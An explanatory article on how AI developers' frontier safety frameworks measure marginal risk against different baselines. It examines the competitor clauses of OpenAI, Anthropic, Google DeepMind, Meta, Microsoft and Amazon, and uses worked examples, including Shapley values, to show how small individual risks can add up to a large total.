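# Aggregate risk from many AI developers that each claim low marginal risk

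## What marginal, absolute and aggregate risk mean

In AI governance, aggregate risk is the risk from all developers' models together, including the risk from interactions between them. Companies that train large general-purpose models usually assess each model alone, and increasingly they estimate how much danger it adds to what already exists. Several companies may each correctly conclude that their model adds very little while the total risk climbs. People disagree about whether the total does climb this way, largely because they compare models with different things.

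Developers explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risk from their most capable ("frontier") models in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards against misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of the model. In a typical example, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 rates a model's biological and chemical capability "High" if the model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

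*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers use ability as a stand-in for risk and seldom express likelihood and severity directly. A threshold based on ability therefore doesn't state how likely or severe a harm is. In US aviation, by contrast, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

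### Three measures, one example

Absolute risk is the total chance and severity of harm from a model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline situation. Suppose a thousand people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and 10 of them succeed using search engines and textbooks. Three developers then release models, one after another. Every success does the same harm, so we can compare risks by counting successes.

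| Model, in order of release | Successes if this is the only AI model | Added to a world without AI (10 successes) | Added to the best model already out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 6 | 0 |

The first column of numbers shows absolute risk, and the other two show marginal risk against different baselines. Aggregate risk is the number of successes in a world that contains all three models. If every attacker picks the best model, that number is 16. If some attackers do better by combining models, or if C reaches people who had never heard of A and B, the number is higher, and the table doesn't show how much higher. Adding up a column doesn't give a reliable answer either. The middle column adds up to 17 extra successes because it counts the same attackers three times.

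Let R(S) be the expected harm when the set of models S is available. The absolute risk of a model m is R({m}), its marginal risk is R(S ∪ {m}) − R(S), and the aggregate risk is R of the set of all models in circulation. Most disagreements about marginal risk are about which models to include in S.

### The baselines

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists four baselines that developers and evaluators use.

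A human baseline compares a model's performance with that of people doing the same task. It can show that the model matches a trained specialist, but it doesn't measure how much the model would help an attacker. An attacker working alone may gain a great deal from such a model, while one who already has access to a specialist gains little.

OpenAI's biological threshold uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's equivalent refers to a baseline without generative AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model, before counting safeguards. The choice of year matters somewhat, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and a 2023 baseline may already include a fairly capable chatbot. The Forum, an industry body whose members at the time were six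 large US developers, says fixed dates provide consistency and clear benchmarks. It also objects that they could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that they miss changes in the threat unrelated to AI.

A developer can conveniently compare a new model with its own earlier one, since it has full access to both. The UK's AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison in 2024, when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The method is good at catching sudden jumps in risk but bad at catching gradual increases. Even without competitors, a developer could release ten models in a row, each barely riskier than the last, and every one would pass.

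A developer that uses a competitor's model as its baseline does not control that baseline, which changes whenever a rival releases a new model. The developer also has to judge the abilities and safeguards of a system it did not build. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the further concern that if companies include the systems they anticipate from competitors in their baselines, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

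Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice of baseline to two kinds, the distinction that matters most for aggregate risk. A pre-AI baseline is a fixed comparison with a world without modern AI models; their example is the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest AI models already available, so it moves as new ones appear.

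Suppose the developer of model C in the table has promised strong safeguards for any model that adds five or more successes. C adds six against a pre-AI baseline, which makes it high-risk, but none against a post-AI baseline. Both figures are correct. Real frameworks can also classify the same model differently, because the definition of a threshold often includes a baseline. A model that gives novices the same dangerous help as one already in wide use would cross OpenAI's biological threshold, which uses a 2021 baseline. But it could stay under the "critical" threshold in Meta's framework of February 2025, which covers a model only if a given catastrophe scenario would not occur without it.

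Chen and Alaga reviewed the developers' policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use. They mainly warn that, after a shift to post-AI baselines, each model can look safe as an increment while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They present this as a potential danger, not as something they have observed. The Frontier Model Forum calls the same process "risk creep", a gradual rise in total risk through steps that each look small against a moving baseline. The fact that the developers' own association describes the problem suggests that the mechanism is not in much doubt. It is harder to establish how large the steps are and whether they add up.

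A good argument for the post-AI baseline is that if attackers can turn to B, stronger safeguards on C will not bring the number of successes below 16, and C's developer will have spent time and money for nothing. A pre-AI baseline flags C as dangerous without identifying anything C's developer could do alone that would help. But it does show that successes have risen from 10 to 16, which the post-AI comparison leaves out once B is released. Chen and Alaga do not ask developers to abandon either baseline. They recommend that developers state which one they use, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high.

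### How marginal risk entered AI policy

The idea of marginal risk entered AI policy through an argument about open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify them and nobody can recall them. In 2023 a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on their benefits and risks. Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others responded with a policy brief urging people to consider the risk of open models relative to closed models or earlier technology, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a Columbia University conference.

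The full version of the argument followed in February 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, thought that much of the alarm about open models skipped a step. A language model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so could the internet. They proposed that any analysis of misuse should go through six steps:

1. name the threat and who would carry it out;
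2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that exist without them;
4. give evidence of the added risk;
5. judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. They concluded only that those six could not show an increase in risk on their own, not that the studies were wrong.

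The method could also produce findings against openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for sexualised fake images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to a particular victim, run them on a phone and get round the safeguards, and defences looked hard to build. They judged it low for automated discovery of software flaws, but that finding was about the models of early 2024 and is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

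Later uses of the idea have extended it beyond its original purpose. Kapoor and colleagues compared one way of releasing a model with closed release or older technology. They did not propose that a company should lower its own safeguards because a rival's are weaker. But their default comparison was with the status quo, which changes with every release. They also listed limits directly relevant to aggregate risk. The framework does not weigh benefits against risks, cover unforeseen dangers, or bring about coordination among the parties that would need to act together.

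Marginal risk is appealing partly for practical reasons. Williams and colleagues explain that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence from which to calculate an absolute probability, but a comparison can still be meaningful. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for much more ordinary AI systems that replace an existing process. The true outcomes often arrive late, cost too much to collect or never become known, so the workable test is to compare the new system with the old one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to make such a comparison for catastrophic risks. The method is to estimate each part of an attack scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert feedback, and then to estimate how much the models add.

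Marginal risk is also attractive because it isolates what a decision changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote together, argues that an open model adds little risk if it merely reproduces abilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The framework therefore calls for the most intensive testing, outside audit and monitoring when a release exceeds the best closed models, and only simplified evaluation and self-governance when it falls well below them. But it also warns that small increases across successive releases can compound into a substantial total, and asks developers to review periodically whether the trend has changed the right threshold for release.

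*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends comparing risk with a baseline mainly where AI worsens an existing problem, such as cyberattacks. It adds that the increase should be expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Before AI existed, there was no risk of an AI system escaping human control, so the marginal and absolute risk of such an event are equal when measured against a pre-AI baseline.

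### Three ways many developers could raise the total

The spread of capable models is one way aggregate risk can rise. Near-frontier developers, whose models trail the most capable ones by months rather than years, release abilities that only the leaders had shortly before. This can raise the total even if their models are no more dangerous than the leaders'. Williams and colleagues argue that harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of a suicidal user, probably grows with the number of people exposed. For misuse, they doubt that attackers always know which model would help them most or can easily switch to it, and they think two risky models probably offer an attacker more than one does.

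Open releases can also raise the post-AI baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove, and once a skilled team has removed them and published the result, people without that skill can download it. The baseline may fall if a developer withdraws a closed model, but a developer cannot withdraw published parameters, so each open release raises the baseline at least until society's defences improve.

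The remaining channel is competitive pressure on the leading developers. A leader that sees a rival release a comparable model with weaker safeguards may weaken its own, and some frameworks contain a competitor clause that permits this. Williams and colleagues observe that when a company measures itself against its competitors, the least responsible developer in effect sets the standard for the industry. This channel can raise total risk even if no attacker ever uses the rival's model, because the added risk comes from the leaders' own decisions. The channels also reinforce one another, since open release speeds up the spread of capable models, and both give leaders more occasions to invoke a competitor clause.

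### Two meanings of "below the threshold"

A developer that describes its model as below the threshold may mean that tests did not find the dangerous abilities named in its framework, or that the company or its model is below a legal cut-off. California's Senate Bill 53 requires "large frontier developers", which it defines by training compute and annual revenue, to publish a framework. Those developers then define their own capability thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise has its signatories define measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

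Computing power and revenue are easy to check, but they are poor measures of what a particular model can do. A large company with a mediocre model must produce a framework, even though the model may cross none of its thresholds. A small company that adapts a strong open-weight model to laboratory work may have a system that would cross a leading developer's biological threshold, yet not be required to test it.

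## What safety frameworks say about other developers' models

Developers wrote their safety frameworks to limit their own models, but the largest companies' frameworks now also refer to other companies' models. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues compared the frameworks of thirteen organisations and found that at least six refer to marginal risk relative to competitors, explicitly or implicitly. The six are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The same six companies made up the Frontier Model Forum when it warned about risk creep in June 2025.

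All six companies adopted their comparisons with other developers' models between mid-October 2024 and mid-April 2025. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained only an emergency exception, and the first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such comparison.

The other seven organisations were Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia and Shanghai AI Lab. The count is "at least six" because one of their frameworks may contain a vaguer comparison. A developer that trails the leaders may also need a competitor clause less, because if its models lack the abilities its thresholds describe, it doesn't have to add stronger safeguards and so has none to lower.

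Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (March 2026) discusses Anthropic's new policy but does not update this count. The two companies with the most explicit clauses both remain on the list. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the count, but the new version refers to competitors at greater length than before. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework in September 2026.

The comparisons enter the six frameworks at different points, and this affects how much an outsider can see.

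| Developer and version | What the developer compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Any other way the same catastrophe could happen | Whether the model reaches the "critical" threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
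| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model reaches a threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | The recommended level of security |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Rival models above the same threshold with weaker safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires of itself |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Rivals' abilities and safeguards | Whether Anthropic goes ahead, and which commitments bind it |

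### Comparisons built into the threshold

Meta's critical threshold covers only a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that could not happen without it. Suppose two companies release models that can each guide an amateur group through the same attack. If either model were unavailable, the group could still use the other. Read literally, Meta's threshold covers neither model, even though the attack could not happen without at least one of them. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the threshold, and Meta may apply it more cautiously than the wording requires.

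Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release models below the critical threshold. Williams and colleagues think this makes Meta more likely to choose lighter safeguards. Other companies then count Meta's models among those already available, so a lenient decision at Meta can lead them to be more lenient too.

When Microsoft decides whether a model has one of the capabilities it tracks, and at what level, it considers the model's "marginal capability uplift" over tools and information that people can already get, explicitly including "currently available open-weights models". This is a post-AI baseline, so another company's open release could lower the level that Microsoft assigns to its own model.

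Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, both for weapons of mass destruction and for offensive cyber operations. Its example of an existing tool is internet search. Amazon's baseline is close to pre-AI if it counts only tools of that kind, and post-AI if it also counts other companies' chatbots. Williams and colleagues say only that existing tools might include other models, so Amazon is the weakest example on their list.

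When a company's threshold measures only what a model adds beyond available alternatives, a model that adds little never crosses it. Stronger safeguards never apply, so the company has none to lower and no change to announce. An outsider would see only that the model is below the threshold, and could not easily tell whether the model is weak or the alternatives are strong.

### OpenAI's conditions for adjusting safeguards

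OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses fixed definitions for its risk levels, and its biological threshold, for example, has a 2021 baseline. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and a model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A rival's release cannot move a model out of these levels, but it can change what OpenAI requires of itself once a model reaches one.

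A short section headed "Marginal risk" covers the case in which another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its safeguards in that area of capability, but only if it:

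- assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Confirming the situation would be hard, because OpenAI would have to judge a rival's model when developers struggle to judge their own. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stronger safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A rival's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside, since companies keep some confidential and others can't be seen in the model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues describe these difficulties and add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

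A company can more easily justify lowering its own safeguards if it overestimates a rival's abilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards, and commercial pressure gives it reason to make both mistakes. Joint testing would help. OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models, but Williams and colleagues found no framework that explains how its company would carry out these checks.

Only the condition on overall risk concerns the total. OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase or say how to estimate one, and Williams and colleagues doubt that total risk would stay level in most of the cases they consider. OpenAI would also apply the condition to each adjustment separately. Its framework contains no running total, so several adjustments could each be judged small even if their combined effect were large.

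OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer sets no minimum level of protection. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 40 of every 100 dangerous attempts and OpenAI's stop 95. OpenAI could drop to 41 and keep this promise. If the rival then fell to 10, OpenAI could fall to 11. Only the condition on overall risk would limit these reductions.

Public acknowledgement is the most useful of the conditions to outsiders, because they would learn that a leading developer had lowered its safeguards and why. But it also creates a legal risk for the company. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer that recognises a risk, adds a safeguard against it and then weakens that safeguard would find it hard to argue in court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

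OpenAI can also take rivals' models into account without using this section, and so without having to declare an adjustment. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommends whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. Among other things, the group weighs "the baseline risk from other deployments", which it judges by looking at rivals' models above the same thresholds and public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI attaches no special conditions to this step, though it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. The company's leadership then decides, under the oversight of a board committee.

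OpenAI describes its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European code of practice. That document contains no competitor clause. It commits OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring the risk down. It also covers smaller catastrophes, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the marginal-risk section, it would therefore still have to justify the remaining risk under this framework, although OpenAI would itself judge what is acceptable.

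OpenAI may change the marginal-risk section of its *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

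### Google DeepMind's argument from universal adoption

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the reasoning behind it. The September version says the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied", and that they would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

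The marginal risk argument is strongest for security against theft. If five companies hold equally capable models and one guards its trained parameters badly, a determined thief will go to that one, and the other four will have spent heavily for little public benefit. The argument is much weaker for harm that a company's model does to its own users, since better safeguards protect those users whatever other companies do.

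Google DeepMind applies marginal-risk reasoning mainly to security. It may adjust its recommended security level if a model's abilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the parameters outweigh the risks. In the passages that Williams and colleagues reproduce, it attaches none of OpenAI's conditions, such as announcing a change or staying more protective than the weakest developer. The same argument could equally be used to excuse lower security or to call for common rules. A year later, Anthropic used a version of it both to call for common rules and to justify making fewer promises of its own.

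### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic has changed its treatment of competitors more often than any other developer. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government authorities. The policy gave the example of a clearly bad actor scaling up its AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, in a situation where AI would help with the defence.

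Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), released in October 2024, added the broader competitor clause. The clause applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

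The two clauses rest on different reasons. Under the 2023 clause, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions because a powerful model might help prevent a disaster. Under the 2024 clause, it would have done so because its own share of the added risk was small, which is the marginal-risk argument. That argument applies in far more situations because it requires neither an emergency nor a defensive use. The 2024 clause also no longer required Anthropic to consult the government first, and Anthropic did not commit to remaining more protective than the other developer, a commitment OpenAI later made.

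The clause was in a footnote, and it remained there in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The first page of that version still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, but that many readers thought the promise to pause was binding and the company did not correct them.

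### Version 3 and the collective action argument

Before the rewrite, one of the framework's thresholds, called AI R&D-4, was a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks of misaligned behaviour. According to the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps online, the company judged on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later, with only one, higher threshold for automated research.

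The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is the fourth revision of version 3 and took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on several developers. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

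The argument depends on Anthropic's claims that it would lose its position if it paused and that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic gives no evidence for either claim in the policy and has an obvious interest in believing both. Williams and Freund still accept that the collective action problem is real. They also report a reason that doesn't depend on competitors. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

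Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other developers' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At lower levels of capability, the two differ little. For models that could help people who have basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining its existing protections and also expects to meet its industry recommendation.

The gap between Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations for the industry widens as models become more capable. Once a model can stand in for the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind, Anthropic commits to apply protections at least as strong as today's to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that every developer should be able to argue strongly that attackers will not become significantly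 more likely to cause catastrophe. That would probably require the security level that the research organisation RAND calls SL4, which is meant to resist theft by states. Under its old policy, Anthropic presented comparable future security as its own obligation.

### How Anthropic may use marginal risk now

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its models, including the most dangerous ones it uses only internally. It commits to estimating the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and to acknowledging when that risk is significant, even if its own contribution to the total is small. Its thresholds for weapons are also partly tied to a fixed date. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

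Marginal risk comes back in when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead. If it finds that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies proceeding partly by its small added share, it must discuss four further matters in the report:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits come from continuing;
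- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

If the marginal argument plays "a major role" in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The Trust is an outside body that can elect members of the board.

Anthropic's procedure is the fullest that any of the six companies has published for cases where each developer adds little risk but the total is high. It makes the decision to go ahead more visible than the 2024 footnote did, and management no longer makes that decision alone. But Anthropic itself decides whether industry-wide risk is high and whether the marginal-risk argument played a major or minor role, and the policy sets no level of total risk at which the board and the trust would have to refuse.

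### Appendix A

The old clause allowed Anthropic to do less if a competitor behaved badly. In Appendix A of the current policy, Anthropic instead promises to do more in certain situations. Two of the appendix's three commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or that probably explain a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified in version 3.4 that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they merely kept progress from slowing down.

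Anthropic commits to requiring a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk if it has, or will soon have, a model that puts it well ahead and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments for safety, it says it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary.

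Anthropic's remaining commitment applies at any level of capability. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's commitments to delay do not cover the case that matters most for aggregate risk. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors have highly capable models, and one competitor cannot show that its model is safe. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and its competitors are not all responsible. Neither applies under uncertainty either, because both require clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but it does not commit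 to it.

Anthropic may already have reached the point at which the appendix matters. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that by 10 November 2026 Anthropic had changed the wording of its stock-market filing from "may imminently meet" to "has met" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development. The evidence is second-hand, since the Swedish news site took the wording from CASRAI, an organisation concerned with research administration. If the report is right, the commitments that bind Anthropic now depend largely on how it assesses its rivals.

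### GovAI's assessment of version 3

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to version 3 but came to view it more favourably after studying it. Their main worry was the loss of the commitment to pause. Under that commitment, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and perhaps brought in regulators, and a pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger serious. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if it found the risk unacceptable and Anthropic released the model anyway. They give the loss of the commitment less weight than other critics do, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

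Critics also worry that some of the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may copy the weaker commitments without the Risk Reports or published safety goals that accompany them. They argue that if the central problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic be campaigning harder for regulation. They think the company could have made more unilateral promises, such as a minimum level of spending on safety or board approval for every model above a certain capability. Most of the new transparency also relies on Anthropic's own reporting. The company must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information from the public version, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

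In their favourable case, they compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the pause commitment and honoured it, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the commitment and relied on the footnote when the time came, which would have given it an incentive to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer other measures, which is the option they prefer. They also credit Anthropic for leaving its existing safeguards in place, for reporting on models it uses internally, and for promising to match better safeguards elsewhere, which could encourage competitors to improve.

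Their objection to relying on the footnote also applies to OpenAI, which has the same incentive to find that an adjustment would not meaningfully raise overall risk. Anthropic has that incentive too under version 3, whenever it wants to proceed while industry-wide risk is high. Its main check on the incentive is approval by the board and the trust, which works only if they are willing to reject an analysis that the company's staff prepared.

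Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. Its old policy started with a high level of future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors failed to match it. The new policy starts with a lower level, and Anthropic will add safeguards if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead. With one persistently careless competitor, both policies could result in the same safeguards. But under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to lower its safeguards and admit that the overall risk was high, whereas under the new one the stronger safeguards would never come into force.

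### No framework caps the total

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a limit on aggregate risk or describes how to measure it, and Williams and colleagues report no such limit or method in the other four developers' frameworks. OpenAI's condition on overall risk and Anthropic's industry-wide assessment both require someone to judge the total risk, but neither company provides a unit, a figure or an outside body to check the result.

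Even Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations apply to one developer at a time. Under them, each developer should argue that attackers who use its products or steal its models will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Twenty developers could each honestly make that argument while adding a small amount of risk that they consider insignificant, and nobody would be responsible for adding up the twenty increases. Anthropic partly addresses this by recommending that third parties govern all relevant developers, decide which of them must present a case for safety, and judge whether each case is adequate.

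The Frontier Model Forum raised the problem of risk creep and suggested that harmonised industry practices might help. Williams and colleagues note that it is still unclear what these practices would be. The Forum's members would first have to agree on a baseline for measuring marginal risk. Their current baselines range from the technology available in a fixed year to the open-weight models available at the time of assessment.

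## How small risks add up, and when they do not

When ten developers each report a 1% risk, the total risk is nearly 10% if the dangers are independent and 1% if all ten reports describe the same danger. The reports would look the same in either case.

As before, R(S) is the risk when the set of models S is available. If N is the set of all models in circulation, a developer's marginal risk is R(N) minus R(N without its model), which is how far the risk would fall if that developer alone withdrew. Effective altruists often measure a person's impact in the same way, as the value of the world with that person minus its value without them. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, calls this "counterfactual impact" and argues that it misleads when several parties contribute to one outcome, and the arithmetic is the same when that outcome is a harm.

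The table applies the subtraction to two developers. Either model alone would create a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the risk without AI is zero. All the worked figures are hypothetical.

| How the models relate | Risk with both available | Marginal risk of each | Sum of the marginal risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hazards | 1.99% | 0.99% | 1.98% |
| Perfect substitutes | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Complements | 5% | 4% | 8% |

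### Independent hazards

Two developers' risks are independent if one's failure doesn't change the probability of the other's. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model. The probability that all ten avoid it is 0.99^10, about 90.4%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 9.6%. Adding the ten risks gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts the rare cases of two or more failures more than once.

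If one of the ten developers withdrew, the total risk would fall to about 8.6%. That developer's marginal risk is therefore about 0.9%, almost all of the 1% it creates by itself. Comparing it with its competitors does very little to justify its risk here, since a rival's recklessness doesn't make the developer's own accident less likely. Each developer can truthfully call its risk low on either measure, even though the total is about ten times as high.

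A limit on each developer's risk controls the total only if it depends on the number of developers. If society would tolerate a total of 5%, ten developers would have to stay at about 0.5% each. A uniform limit of 1% allows a total of 9.6% with ten developers and 18% with twenty, even if all of them comply. Risk also accumulates over time. If ten developers each run a 1% risk every year, the chance of at least one failure within a decade is 63%.

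A single developer faces the same problem across different kinds of risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that safety frameworks tend to treat the acceptability of each kind of risk separately, and often don't explain how to judge the risks together. A developer with a 1% chance of disaster in each of four independent areas has a 3.9% chance of at least one, and ten such developers, if independent of each other, have a 33% chance between them. These figures count every disaster equally, which is hard to defend for harms as different as biological attacks, financial losses and the erosion of public trust. Ziosi and colleagues list the criteria for combining such risks as an open problem.

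Once the total risk is large, marginal risk can mislead even for independent hazards. If a hundred developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 63%, but each developer's marginal risk is only 0.37%, because the catastrophe would probably happen without it. A developer's marginal risk falls as the risk from other sources rises, even if its own safety does not improve.

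### Perfect substitutes

Two models are perfect substitutes if they help the same attackers to the same extent, so that nobody gains from having both. If one developer withdraws its model, attackers use the other and the risk stays at 1%. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its model adds no risk, and the two marginal risks sum to zero even though the models together create a risk of 1%.

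If both developers withdrew, the full 1% would disappear, so it is a mistake to infer from the two zeros that nothing would change. The same subtraction can measure this joint effect if it removes a group of models instead of one, but then somebody has to assess the group.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, offers a way to divide the total among the contributors. It imagines the models arriving in every possible order, records what each adds on arrival, and takes the average. With two substitutes, A adds 1% if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so its share is 0.5%, and so is B's. For n models, the share of model i is

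φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ R(S ∪ {i}) − R(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of models that excludes i. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the models in S arrive before i. The EA Forum's *Shapley values* lists the properties that make the method attractive: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and the actual order of arrival doesn't matter.

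The earlier example of a thousand attackers shows how different the three ways of counting can be. Ten attacks succeed without AI, 15 with model A alone, and 16 whenever B or C is available, assuming every attacker uses the best available model.

| Model | Successes added on release | Successes added now, given the other two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2.17 |
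| C | 0 | 0 | 2.17 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A adds five successes in the two orders where it comes first and none in the other four, so its average is 10/6. B and C each add six when they come first and one when they come second, after A, so each averages 13/6. C's developer could truthfully have reported no added risk on the day of release, yet C has a larger share of the total than A because it would have been more dangerous than A if it had come first.

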